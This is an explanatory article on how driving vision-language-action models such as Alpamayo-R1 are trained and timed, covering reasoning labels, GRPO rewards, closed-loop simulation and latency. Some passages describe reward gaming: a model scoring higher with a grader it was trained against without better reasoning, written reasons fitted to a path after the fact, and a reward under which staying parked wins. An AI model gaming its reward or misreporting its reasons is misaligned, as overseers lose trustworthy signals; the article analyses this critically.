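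A paper can also describe features that its main experiments did not use. Alpamayo-R1 supports efficient encoders for seven cameras, but its main results come from the ordinary encoder and two forward-facing cameras. Companies may also deploy a different design from the one they publish. Waymo operates robotaxis, but its EMMA paper presents the model as research and lists reasons why it would be hard to deploy, so the paper is not evidence of what Waymo's cars run.

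## Published training methods: imitation, written reasoning and reinforcement learning

Most developers of driving VLAs start with a general vision-language model and train it on questions about driving, then on recorded human trajectories, then on written reasons for driving decisions, and finally with reinforcement learning. Some models skip a stage, such as NORD, which is not trained on written reasons. Alpamayo-R1 went through every stage, and NVIDIA describes each one in enough detail to show what it adds.

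### General images, then questions about driving

The stages before reinforcement learning nearly all minimize the same quantity, the next-token loss. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, write it for one training example as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t^* \mid y_{<t}^*, \mathcal{X}\big)$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the inputs, $y^*$ is the target output and $L$ is its length in tokens. A correct token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Only the target changes from stage to stage. It can be a caption, an answer, a path or a reason.

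The term $y_{<t}^*$ means that the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own output, a method called teacher forcing. This makes training efficient, but the model is not trained to continue after a mistake.

In general pre-training, a model learns to produce the text that goes with each image, and can then describe a picture and answer questions about it. Developers of driving models often download such a model instead of training one. Rawal et al. and Chen et al. both started from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

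NVIDIA built Alpamayo-R1 on its own Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model for machines that act in the physical world. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, Cosmos-Reason was trained on 3.7 million question-answer samples meant to teach physical common sense. Only 24,700 of these were about driving videos. They contained scene descriptions, ratings of driving difficulty, and reasoning written by the language model DeepSeek-R1 about the next action.

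NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving samples that name the critical objects in a scene and explain the next action. People labelled some of its driving data for weather, traffic rules and the causes of the car's actions. Another vision-language model labelled the rest from the video and the car's recorded motion.

This stage produces a model that can answer questions about traffic. On the LingoQA benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL at the same size. The benchmark grades written answers, so it doesn't measure how much the extra questions improve driving.

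### Imitating recorded trajectories

In the next stage, the model learns to plan from examples drawn from NVIDIA's 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. Each example contains two seconds of history as input and about six seconds of the human driver's motion as the target. The backbone learns, using the next-token loss, to output that motion as action tokens. The separate action expert learns by flow matching, and NVIDIA blocks its loss from changing the backbone.

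These recordings are easy to use for training because the car's own sensors supply the target. Adding more helps up to a point. NVIDIA trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. The best of its six proposed paths was on average 1.016 metres from the human's with 100,000 video segments, 0.880 with 500,000 and 0.874 with 2 million. The last increase quadrupled the data but reduced the distance by less than a centimetre. However, NVIDIA kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model went through the largest set fewer times, and longer training might have produced a larger improvement.

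### Written reasons and the Chain of Causation

A model that has only imitated trajectories can't say why it brakes. To teach that, developers need recordings with written reasons, and NVIDIA found three faults in the free-form reasons of earlier datasets:

- Many were vague. "Be cautious" fits almost any path, so it teaches little about which one to choose.
- Many listed surroundings that had no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather or a wide road.
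- Some cited events that had not happened yet. The annotators had watched the whole clip, so a reason for braking could mention a car that only appeared two seconds later.

NVIDIA's replacement, the Chain of Causation dataset, has 700,000 video segments. Every reason in it must name a decision from a fixed list of 15, seven about speed and eight about sideways movement. "Yield" and "lane change" are two of them. The causes come from an open-ended list that includes other road users, traffic lights and roadworks. For the human labels, the procedure is:

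1. Rules pick out clips in which the car makes a clear decision, and mark a keyframe. When the car reacts to an event, this is usually half a second before it starts to slow down, speed up or steer.
2. An annotator watches the two seconds before the keyframe and notes what could affect the decision.
3. The annotator then watches the following six seconds, rejects the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and selects the first decision the driver made.
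4. The annotator writes a reason that cites only causes noted in step 2, along with any route or traffic-rule information.
5. A second annotator checks the label. A team of experienced auditors checks 10% to 20% of the labels again.

The checkers look for circular reasoning and missing causes. They also prefer the immediate cause. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, the reason given for stopping should be the stopped car in front, not the light.

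Only about a tenth of the data needed this human work. NVIDIA labelled the rest with large vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. The labelling model received the video at two frames per second, along with the car's trajectory and speed. NVIDIA instructed it to identify causes from the first two seconds and to use the later six only to work out the decision.

NVIDIA compared its new structured labels with free-form ones by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered whether the decision was right, whether the causes were present, and whether those causes explained the decision. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships. That figure probably overstates their advantage, because the questions cover exactly the parts that the structured format requires and GPT-5 was also among the models that wrote labels. However, GPT-5's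 verdicts agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

Fine-tuning on this dataset minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{Reason}, a \mid o) = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{Reason} \mid o) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \text{Reason})$$

averaged over the examples, where $o$ is the observation and $a$ is the human's motion. The first term teaches the model to write the reason, and the second to plan the path with the reason in its input. But nothing in the second term forces the model to use the reason, so the loss can be low even if the model plans from the images alone.

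After this stage, a 0.5-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 generated reasons that matched its planned path in only 62% of cases. In one example, it wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and did not continue. It also described a construction site as normal driving, without mentioning the barriers.

### Labels written before and after the action

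The Chain of Causation rules keep later events out of the stated reasons, but they can't ensure that the driver acted for those reasons. Suppose a driver slows down near a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting and the traffic ahead is bunching up. An annotator may write that the car slowed for the pedestrian, although the driver had noticed only the traffic. NVIDIA's procedure doesn't involve the driver, and whoever selects the decision, human or model, has seen what the car did next. The labels are therefore still rationalizations in Kim and colleagues' sense, though written under much stricter rules.

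Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, put the objection formally. Let $A$ be the recorded drive, $S$ the scene beforehand and $L'$ a label that someone wrote afterwards. Then

$$P(A \mid do(L'=\ell'), S) = P(A \mid S), \qquad \text{but in general} \qquad P(A \mid L'=\ell', S) \neq P(A \mid S)$$

The $do$ operator means that an experimenter sets the label. The first equation holds because rewriting a label can't change a drive that is already over. The label still predicts the drive because its writer had watched the drive. A model can therefore learn a strong correlation between text and motion from data in which the text had no effect on the motion.

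Martinez-Sanchez and Greer note that a model trained on such labels may still learn to respond to new instructions, and that robots have learned useful skills from descriptions that people or programs added later. They add that recording the language before the action doesn't prove that it caused the action either, because the driver's destination may explain both the language and the action.

Researchers collected instructions that preceded the driving by recording navigation directions as drivers heard them, along with video and position. An instruction counts as active only after the app or passenger has finished speaking it. The training data contains 17,687 samples from 54 drives with Google Maps, and the test data comes from 28 drives with a human passenger. For the 87 manoeuvres that both announced, Google Maps named the road 93% of the time and the passenger 1%. The passenger used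 words like "here" or "now" for 44% of them, compared with 1% for the app.

Fine-tuning four driving VLAs on the app drives reduced their trajectory error on the passenger drives by 23% to 59%. Little of this improvement came from the instructions. Alpamayo 1.5's average error over three seconds fell from 1.89 to 0.78 metres, and it was 0.77 metres when the researchers deleted the instruction. The model had probably adapted to the camera and the local roads. In a separate test, fine-tuning made Alpamayo 2 Super more responsive to instructions. At 15 metres from the stop line, it followed 55% of instructions to take a different legal route from the one the driver took. Its predictions without an instruction matched those routes 31 percentage points less often.

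No one has yet run the experiment that would settle the original question. Four people have labelled the same videos afterwards, and Martinez-Sanchez and Greer plan to train identical models on the two kinds of language. Their comparison will be limited to directions such as "turn right", which people naturally say in advance. Reasons for braking are harder to record because drivers seldom say them aloud.

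### Reinforcement learning and the GRPO formula

In all the stages so far, the model learns from one correct answer per example. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs for each training scene, and a reward function scores them. There must be a way to compute the score for each scene, but this doesn't always require a reference answer. What the model learns to do depends on what the reward measures.

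The usual method for driving VLAs is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same scene, and each receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

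Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing outputs within the group removes the need for a second network to estimate the expected reward. The full objective also limits the size of each update and usually penalizes moving far from the model that imitation produced.

Dividing by $\sigma$, the spread of the rewards, has an awkward effect. For example, in one scene with four paths, two might crash and score 0 while the other two are safe and score 1. In another scene, all four paths might be safe, with one making slightly more progress.

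| Rewards | Mean | Spread | Advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.025, −0.025, −0.025, 0.075 |

The slightly faster path gets an advantage of 1.73, more than a path gets for avoiding a crash. Rewards of (0, 0, 0, 1) would give the same advantages as the second row, so after the division, GRPO penalizes three slightly slow paths as much as three crashes.

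The size of the whole update follows from a result by Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that when $k$ of $G$ outputs succeed and the rest fail, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to change to make the successful and the failed outputs more likely. For the first scene the factor is $\sqrt{4}/4 = 0.5$. For the second, which GRPO treats as one success in four, it is $\sqrt{3}/4 \approx 0.43$. If the directions differ by similar amounts, a trivial difference in progress moves the model almost as much as the difference between crashing and not crashing. Without the division, the factors would be 0.25 and 0.019, and the crash would count 13 times as much.

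*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes the same bias towards questions on which the answers barely vary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out both the division and an adjustment for the length of the output. In a test on mathematical problems, the model's answers still became longer during training, but no longer grew out of control. That could matter in a car, where extra words take time to generate. Rawal and colleagues adopted Dr. GRPO for NORD.

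When the reward is plain success or failure, the division helps rare successes count. If the model succeeds in only one of eight attempts at a difficult scene, the division makes that scene's factor 66% of the factor for an even split. Without the division, the figure is 44%. In a controlled training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The choice depends on the rewards, because with graded rewards like NAVSIM's, the division can also inflate differences that hardly matter.

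NVIDIA's formula for Alpamayo-R1 subtracts the mean but does not divide by the spread. Each output then gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta A_i)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the better outputs. With $\beta = 1$, a safe path in the first scene gets 2.7 times the weight of one that crashes, while the slightly faster path in the second scene gets only 1.1 times the weight of the others.

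GRPO produces no update from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward. If each output either succeeds, with probability $p$, or fails, the chance that a group of $G$ outputs has equal rewards is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. If a model drives safely in 95% of attempts, 66% of its groups of eight would produce no update.

Imitation makes this worse by narrowing the range of paths a model proposes. Chen and colleagues sampled eight paths per scene from an imitation-trained Qwen2.5-VL, and after four seconds the endpoints were on average only 20 centimetres apart. They widened the range by adding safe alternative paths to the imitation data, then ran reinforcement learning on scenes where the model's attempts had mixed results. The final model scored 90.3 on NAVSIM, up from 87.6 after imitation. Reinforcement learning collapsed when they instead used the whole training set, random scenes or scenes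 that people would find difficult. The model trained on the difficult scenes scored 35.2.

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups with no usable signal, arguing that advantages shrink to zero as the rewards become more alike. But the worked example shows that advantages vanish only if the rewards are identical, or so close that the small constant programmers add to avoid dividing by zero outweighs the spread. Otherwise, near-identical paths still produce full-sized updates from differences that may be noise. These updates may have contributed to the collapse, though the experiments don't separate the two explanations. Collapse is not inevitable, since AutoVLA improved by about 9% with GRPO.

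### The rewards in Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for the quality of its reasoning, for consistency between the reasoning and the path, and for the quality of the path.

A large reasoning model graded the reasoning, and NVIDIA gives DeepSeek-R1 and Cosmos-Reason as examples. The grader received the latest camera images, the Chain of Causation label for the scene and the text that Alpamayo-R1 wrote. It gave 5 if the behaviour and causes in the text fully agreed with the label and 0 if they were unrelated to it or contradicted it. NVIDIA argues that a model can be used because checking a reason is easier than writing one. But the grade measures agreement with labels, most of which were written by another model.

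A simpler program computes the consistency reward. It converts the planned path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't find a decision in the text. The path reward penalizes distance from the human's path, collisions with recorded obstacles, and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

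Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so NVIDIA ran it on only some scenes. About half were those where the model's ranking of its own outputs conflicted most with the rewards, and the rest were chosen at random. The results below are for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, using the most likely of six outputs per scene.

| Training | Distance from human path | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
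|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency come from comparing the first and third rows. With all three rewards, the gains are 42% and 34%, and the model has far fewer close encounters with other road users. The 45% should be read with particular caution because the same kind of grader supplied both the training reward and the final grade. A model trained to match its grader's preferences will score higher even if its reasoning has not otherwise improved.

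The second row shows that when NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, its grade rose by almost half, but the text matched the path less often than before. A developer who measured only the grade would have missed this decline. The consistency reward reversed the decline, at least as measured by the program that computes that reward. The program checks whether the text and path agree, but they could also agree if the model wrote its text to fit a path it would have chosen anyway.

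### Training in closed loop

All of this training used recorded scenes. The model proposed a path, the reward function scored it, and the next scene came from the recording again. The model therefore never had to continue driving from a position its own plan had led to, which is the situation in which imitation fails.

A small calculation shows how serious the failure can be. Suppose a model plans twice a second and each plan adds a sideways error of 5 centimetres. Suppose also that, because the training data contain few views from off-centre, any existing error grows by 20% before the next plan. After $n$ plans the error in metres is

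$$e_n = 0.25\,(1.2^n - 1)$$

which is 1.3 metres after five seconds, enough to leave many lanes. If the model instead corrected 20% of the existing error each time, the car would never be more than 25 centimetres off. On recorded data the two models look identical, because every test starts on the human's path and both make an error of 5 centimetres.

Reinforcement learning on recorded scenes can improve closed-loop driving. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that optimising the model's trajectories for the NAVSIM score with reinforcement learning cut its off-road rate in the AlpaSim simulator from 24% to 12%. *CLEAR* argues that such training is nevertheless insufficient for closed-loop driving, and that the model should also be trained in closed loop. Because VLAs are so large, it recommends using closed-loop training to fine-tune them after imitation learning instead of training them from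 scratch.

*RoaD* (2025) describes a method that keeps the supervised loss. The model drives in simulation and then uses its own drives as new examples to imitate, so the examples include situations that the model itself gets into. In a simulator built from reconstructions of real scenes, this raised the driving score by 41% and reduced collisions by 54%.

NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, an open-source framework from 2026, applies reinforcement learning to complete drives:

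1. AlpaSim sends the model camera images, the car's motion and the route.
2. The model returns a trajectory.
3. AlpaSim moves the car, produces the view from its new position and asks for another trajectory, until the drive ends.
4. AlpaGym scores the whole drive.
5. The training program makes a GRPO update and sends the new parameters to the computers that run the next drives.

A drive scores higher if the model recovers from a drift than if it leaves the road, so the model can learn to recover without a human example. NVIDIA also released a learned traffic model for AlpaGym, so that other vehicles can react to the car instead of repeating their recorded movements.

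The reward has to define good driving, and a simple one can encourage unwanted behavior, such as staying parked. In the example that NVIDIA gives to developers, progress counts +1, a collision −10 and leaving the road −5, with a small penalty for distance from the recorded path. If progress runs from 0 to 1, a model that completes every route but crashes in a fraction $p$ of them averages about $1 - 10p$. A parked car gets about 0 if nothing hits it, so a model that crashes in more than one drive in ten would score better by staying parked. The comparison also depends on the simulated traffic, because the example penalizes any collision, even when another vehicle hits the parked car from behind.

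NVIDIA presents this reward as a starting point and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe. Its guide shows how to run the training but gives no driving scores from before and after it. AlpaGym currently supports the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, which needs at least two graphics processors to train. The full set of reconstructed scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes.

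## Timing measurements: why some models produce no text

A model that writes a reason before it plans can't give the car a new path until the text is finished. This delay is the usual argument for driving VLAs that write no text, or write it only in some scenes. In *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2026) write that a car's control loop has to complete each cycle in roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one response from a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. They take the second range from another 2026 paper, *DriveVLM-RL*.

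### How far the car moves while the model writes

If a model needs 10 to 15 milliseconds per token, a reason of 40 tokens, about two short sentences, takes 400 to 600 milliseconds to write. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 to 8.3 metres before the model starts generating the path.

The car can take twice as long to react as the model takes to make one plan. If the model makes one plan at a time and a pedestrian steps out just after the cameras capture a frame, the model has to finish the current plan before it can make one that accounts for the pedestrian. If each plan includes 400 to 600 milliseconds of writing, the car travels 11 to 17 metres before the second plan is ready.

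Guo and Su's comparison overstates the gap because the language model doesn't have to run inside the control loop. A conventional controller can follow the last trajectory while the model computes the next one, and AutoVLA drove in closed loop with only two plans per second. The car can therefore keep steering while the model generates text, but it responds later to anything new. A half-second delay may matter much more outside a school than on an empty motorway.

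Benchmark scores mostly don't reflect how long a model takes to compute. NAVSIM scores a plan the same way however long the model took to produce it, and tests in CARLA normally pause the simulated world while the model computes. *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) compares models on Bench2Drive. SimLingo had the highest driving score in that comparison but needed 4,139 milliseconds per step. A car moving at 50 km/h would travel 57 metres in that time.

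### Text on every frame

Guo and Su sort driving VLAs into four levels of "Language Residue" by how much language is still active when the car drives. At L4 the full language model runs on every frame, while at L1 language was used only in training.

Alpamayo-R1 is an L4 model, since it writes a reason for every input. NVIDIA reports a time of 99 milliseconds for it, but this does not settle the objection about speed. The measurement was made on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, and *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 717 milliseconds for the successor model, Alpamayo 1.5, on the same type of card.

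| Stage | Alpamayo-R1, timed by NVIDIA | Alpamayo 1.5, timed by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the images and other inputs | 20 ms | 331 ms |
| Writing the reason | 70 ms (40 tokens) | 272 ms (about 16 tokens) |
| Generating the path | 9 ms (5 steps) | 114 ms (8 steps) |
| Total | 99 ms | 717 ms |
| Total without the reason | 29 ms | 445 ms |

(The 331 and 445 milliseconds follow from the other figures by subtraction.)

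Model size probably explains much of the difference. *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't state which size NVIDIA timed, but the model generated 40 tokens in 70 milliseconds, or 1.75 milliseconds per token. Ordinarily, the processor has to read all of the language model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and this card reads about 1.8 terabytes per second. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, so each token would take at least 7.8 milliseconds. A 0.5-billion-parameter model would take about 0.6 milliseconds. The 99-millisecond figure is therefore probably for a small or heavily compressed version, and it is poor evidence of how fast the larger ones run. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and processes 16 images per plan, four from each of four cameras.

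Generating text accounts for only part of the delay in the table. Without writing its reason, Alpamayo 1.5 would still take 445 milliseconds, well over the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as the typical requirement.

Li and colleagues cut the total to 151 milliseconds, mostly by removing repeated work. Three of the four frames from each camera were already in the previous plan's input, so their program reuses the stored results and processes only the new frame. To write faster, they use speculative decoding, in which a small draft network predicts eight tokens at once and the large model checks them in a single run, keeping those that match what it would have produced. The large model accepts 5.6 tokens per run on average, because driving reasons follow a template and are easy to predict. The writing time falls from 272 to 58 milliseconds. The program also skips half of the flow-matching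 steps and stores each of the backbone's parameters in four bits. With these changes, the best of six proposed paths was about 8 centimetres further from the human driver's path, while the error of a single proposed path fell by 13 centimetres.

A reason of 16 tokens is only about a dozen words. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons of 300 to 500 tokens, divided into fields such as weather, lanes, traffic lights and critical objects. Its method, FastDriveCoT, writes fields that don't depend on each other at the same time, adding one token to each field per run. Suppose the fields for weather, traffic signs and traffic lights take 20, 30 and 40 tokens, and a summary of the traffic rules takes 25. Writing them in sequence takes 115 runs. The summary depends on the signs and lights, but the first three fields can be written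 together, so parallel writing takes 40 + 25 = 65 runs. The extra tokens in each run add very little time because the processor reads the parameters once for all of them.

Writing the reasoning in parallel made it 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, but a complete plan still took between 2.7 and 8.4 seconds on an A100 data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h travels 37 to 117 metres in that time. In one of the four set-ups, the parallel version also lost more than half of the accuracy gained from reasoning. Sequential reasoning had reduced the average path error over three seconds from 0.84 to 0.56 metres, while parallel reasoning reduced it only to 0.72 metres.

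Software also affects latency. The smallest model in these tests, with 0.5 billion parameters, still needed roughly 20 to 30 milliseconds per token when generating tokens one at a time, more than ten times NVIDIA's figure. One likely cause, according to Li and colleagues, is that the graphics processor can sit idle between tokens while the main processor schedules the next piece of work. A difference in latency between two papers may therefore reflect the software or hardware more than the model's design. Guo and Su add that few papers report timings on automotive hardware.

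### Text on selected frames

At L3 the language model stays in the car but runs only when something triggers it. DualDriveVLA, a 2026 model that Guo and Su describe, pairs a vision-only network with a vision-language model. A learned scorer selects about 15% of scenes for the language model. The system scored 91.0 on NAVSIM and ran 1.9 times as fast as one that used the language model for every scene. A variant that always runs both networks and keeps the better plan scored 92.1.

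A speed-up of 1.9 is surprisingly small for a system that skips the language model in 85% of scenes. Let $s$ be the time the language model takes, and $f$ the time for the vision network and the scorer. If those two run in every scene, the average time is

$$f + 0.15\,s = \frac{s}{1.9}$$

which gives $f \approx 0.38\,s$. The fast part is evidently not very fast. When the scorer does call for the language model, the car waits for both parts, or $1.38\,s$, which is longer than if the language model had run alone. On these assumptions the average improves and the worst case gets worse, in exactly the scenes that the scorer has marked as difficult. Since the car needs every plan on time, the worst case is the more important figure. A car could avoid the wait by following the vision network's plan until the language model finishes, as in a dual system.

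The trigger can also be wrong. AdaThinkDrive, another L3 model, chooses between answering directly and reasoning first, which cuts its running time on NAVSIM by 14%. Guo and Su object that its developers evaluated this choice only for efficiency and did not examine what happens when the model treats a dangerous scene as easy. They also warn that attackers could exploit a trigger, because it links something visible on the road to a change in the car's behaviour.

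### Reasoning in internal vectors

L2 models reason in an intermediate stage but never turn that reasoning into words. Text is slow to generate, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LaST-VLA* that it also leaves out much of the geometry in an image. They add that a planner may follow a mistaken sentence even when the image contradicts it.

LaST-VLA instead generates a series of internal vectors and then the path. Vectors have no obvious right answer to learn from, and Luo and colleagues found that training was unstable when only the final path was supervised. They therefore took targets from two other networks. One is Cosmos, a video world model whose features represent how a scene changes. The other is VGGT, which estimates 3D geometry from images. The training loss is

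$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \lambda_w \lVert p^{\text{dyn}} - F_{\text{Cosmos}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_g \lVert p^{\text{geo}} - F_{\text{VGGT}} \rVert^2$$

where $p^{\text{dyn}}$ and $p^{\text{geo}}$ are the model's own vectors after a small adapter has converted them to the right format, and the $F$ terms are the targets. In the first phase, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_g$ are 1 and $\lambda_a$ is only 0.01. The part that writes the path can't access the image during this phase, so everything it needs has to pass through the vectors. The second phase reverses the weights and restores access to the image.

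After further training with GRPO, LaST-VLA scored 91.3 on NAVSIM. Its speed is harder to judge because, as Guo and Su point out, Luo and colleagues report no latency. The model still has to run many times in sequence, since it produces its vectors one after another and then writes the waypoints as text tokens. Once the second phase gives the planner access to the image again, the planner does not have to use the vectors.

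Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ColaVLA*, get rid of the long sequence. Their model needs three runs of the language model per plan:

1. The model processes the whole scene, and a small network selects the visual tokens that matter most for the car's current motion.
2. The model processes those tokens again, along with a set of vectors that stand for manoeuvres such as an unprotected left turn or hard braking, and selects a manoeuvre.
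3. The model turns the selected manoeuvre into a complete path, producing all the points at once.

Writing a 40-token reason would take 40 runs of the model before it produced a path. ColaVLA takes two runs, and engineers can still see which manoeuvre it selected, though not why.

### Language only in training

Orion-Lite, an L1 model, has no language model in the car. Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman distilled it from ORION, whose language model has 7 billion parameters. ORION and similar models usually produce no text while driving. The language model receives a fixed prompt and returns a vector, which a separate planner uses to generate the path. Gu and colleagues conclude that the language model serves as an oversized feature extractor.

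They replaced it with a six-layer network of 0.1 billion parameters and trained that network to output the same vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \frac{1}{C}\,\lVert z_{\text{student}} - z_{\text{teacher}} \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the planning vector and $C$ is its length. The student also learned from recorded trajectories and from penalties for collisions and for crossing road boundaries. The sizes of 7 billion and 0.1 billion parameters cover only the replaced part, not the large vision encoder that each system also has.

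Orion-Lite replaces ORION's language model with a part that runs 150 times as fast. On an A6000 graphics card, this cut the time per step from 806 to 267 milliseconds and memory use from 31 to 8 gigabytes, so the language model must have accounted for about 540 of the 806 milliseconds. If ORION was running in its usual mode, the language model took that long without writing any text. Turning off text output saves only the time spent writing, so a developer who needs to save more has to remove or shrink the language model. Orion-Lite is still too slow for a 100-millisecond limit because the vision encoder has become the bottleneck.

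Orion-Lite's driving score on Bench2Drive was 80.6, compared with 77.7 for ORION. This gain may not mean much, because the paper's own tables disagree by more than that. For what appears to be the same student trained without the teacher's vectors, one table reports 73.9 and another 77.4. Language may also still contribute indirectly, since Orion-Lite inherited a vision encoder that ORION had trained together with its language model. With a general-purpose encoder, fine-tuned on driving but without the teacher's vectors, the student reached only 72.4. A more controlled comparison would be needed to show whether language itself made the difference.

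### Text that was never there, or that nobody trained

Once it is in the car, Orion-Lite is a vision-action model like UniAD, which never had a text decoder. Other models have a decoder but don't use it while driving. ORION, for example, produces no text while driving but can answer questions about the scene if its operators prompt it to.

A model fine-tuned only on actions may lose its ability to produce text. *RAF-VLA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and trained it with losses for good paths and useful internal features. These losses don't depend on text, so training can overwrite parameters needed for text without making the loss worse. NORD, which outputs only action tokens, faces the same risk. Driving benchmarks don't measure how much of the ability remains, and restoring it takes further training.

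Guo and Su's levels don't separate models that produce text from models that don't very well. Guo and Su place MindDrive at L4 because its language model runs on every frame, but according to Gu and colleagues, its path comes from internal features rather than text. A model can therefore be at L4 without producing any text for a person to read.

### Future images as a training aid

Some driving VLAs learn to predict future camera images as well as the car's path. A recorded path gives the model only a few numbers per example to learn from, whereas a future image contains thousands of details about how the scene changed. Predicting these images can teach the model features that also help with planning.

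Some models, such as DriveVLA-W0, predict future images during training but skip this step when driving. The car doesn't need the images, and producing one is slow because the model has to generate it token by token or remove noise in many steps. At Alpamayo-R1's speed of 1.75 milliseconds per token, even a small image of 160 tokens would take 280 milliseconds.

RAF-VLA generates no images even in training. Kim and colleagues pass the real future frames from the recording through a frozen encoder taken from Cosmos, and train the model's internal vectors to match the result:

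$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h \in \{1\,\text{s},\,4\,\text{s}\}} \big\lVert f(I_{t+h}) - g(Z_{t,h}) \big\rVert^2$$

$I_{t+h}$ is the frame recorded one or four seconds later, $f$ is the encoder, $Z_{t,h}$ is the model's vectors for that moment, and $g$ is a small network that converts them to the encoder's format. The model never receives the future frame as input. After training, Kim and colleagues discard $f$ and $g$, leaving only a few extra vectors in the model.

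This raised the NAVSIM score from 87.9 to 89.1 before reinforcement learning, and from 88.9 to 90.0 after it. Training took 3.8% longer. On an H200, a data-centre processor, the time per plan rose from 152 to 153 milliseconds. Predicting features of the future can therefore help without image generation, but the comparison doesn't include a version of the same model that generates images, which might have scored higher.

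### XPeng's second-generation system

Speed is also a reported reason for one commercial design. CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Becomes XPENG's First Customer for VLA 2.0 Intelligent Driving System* describes a system from the Chinese carmaker XPeng that goes from vision to action without a language step, although the "L" in its name stands for "language". According to the article, converting camera input into language-based reasoning can add latency and limit how well a system copes with varied environments.

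The article includes no latency measurements and no comparison with a version of the system that writes text. It reports a 23% improvement in "driving efficiency" in early tests, but removing the language step isn't the only difference between XPeng's new system and older ones. The article doesn't mention whether XPeng used language in training, so the system could belong at L1 or have no connection to language.

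### What the car loses without text

A model without text output can still take text instructions, such as the navigation command that LaST-VLA receives. But a passenger who asks why the car has stopped gets no answer, and an engineer who reviews the drive finds a path with no stated reason.

Text can also support automatic checks. NVIDIA lists monitoring while the car drives as one advantage of written reasoning. A separate program could raise an alarm if the text includes "yield to the cyclist" but the planned path has the car speeding up. Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward is based on a similar comparison during training. A model that reasons in internal vectors provides no written reasoning to compare with the path, and Guo and Su list the difficulty of inspecting these vectors as an open problem in the field.

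Missing text matters most after a crash. If a car hits a cyclist, investigators may have the camera images, the car's motion and the planned path, but these don't show why the model chose that path. If the model had written "road clear, keep speed", they would first check whether it had failed to detect the cyclist, while "yield to the cyclist" would lead them to look for a fault between the reason and the path. Without text, they would have to rerun the model on altered images or study its internal features. A car that writes in only 15% of scenes may have no text from the moment of the crash. Another model could write an explanation afterwards, but that explanation would be a guess about why the first model chose the path. Even text from the driving model itself helps only if it matches what determined the path, which needs separate testing.

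The timing argument applies only to text that the model has to finish before the path. An answer to a passenger can take several seconds, and a log entry can be finished after the manoeuvre. Gu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could generate a path quickly while producing longer reasoning in parallel, with no added delay. The reasoning would come too late to improve that path, but people could still read it. Latency is therefore a good reason to avoid generating long text before the path, but a much weaker reason to build a model that can't produce text at all.

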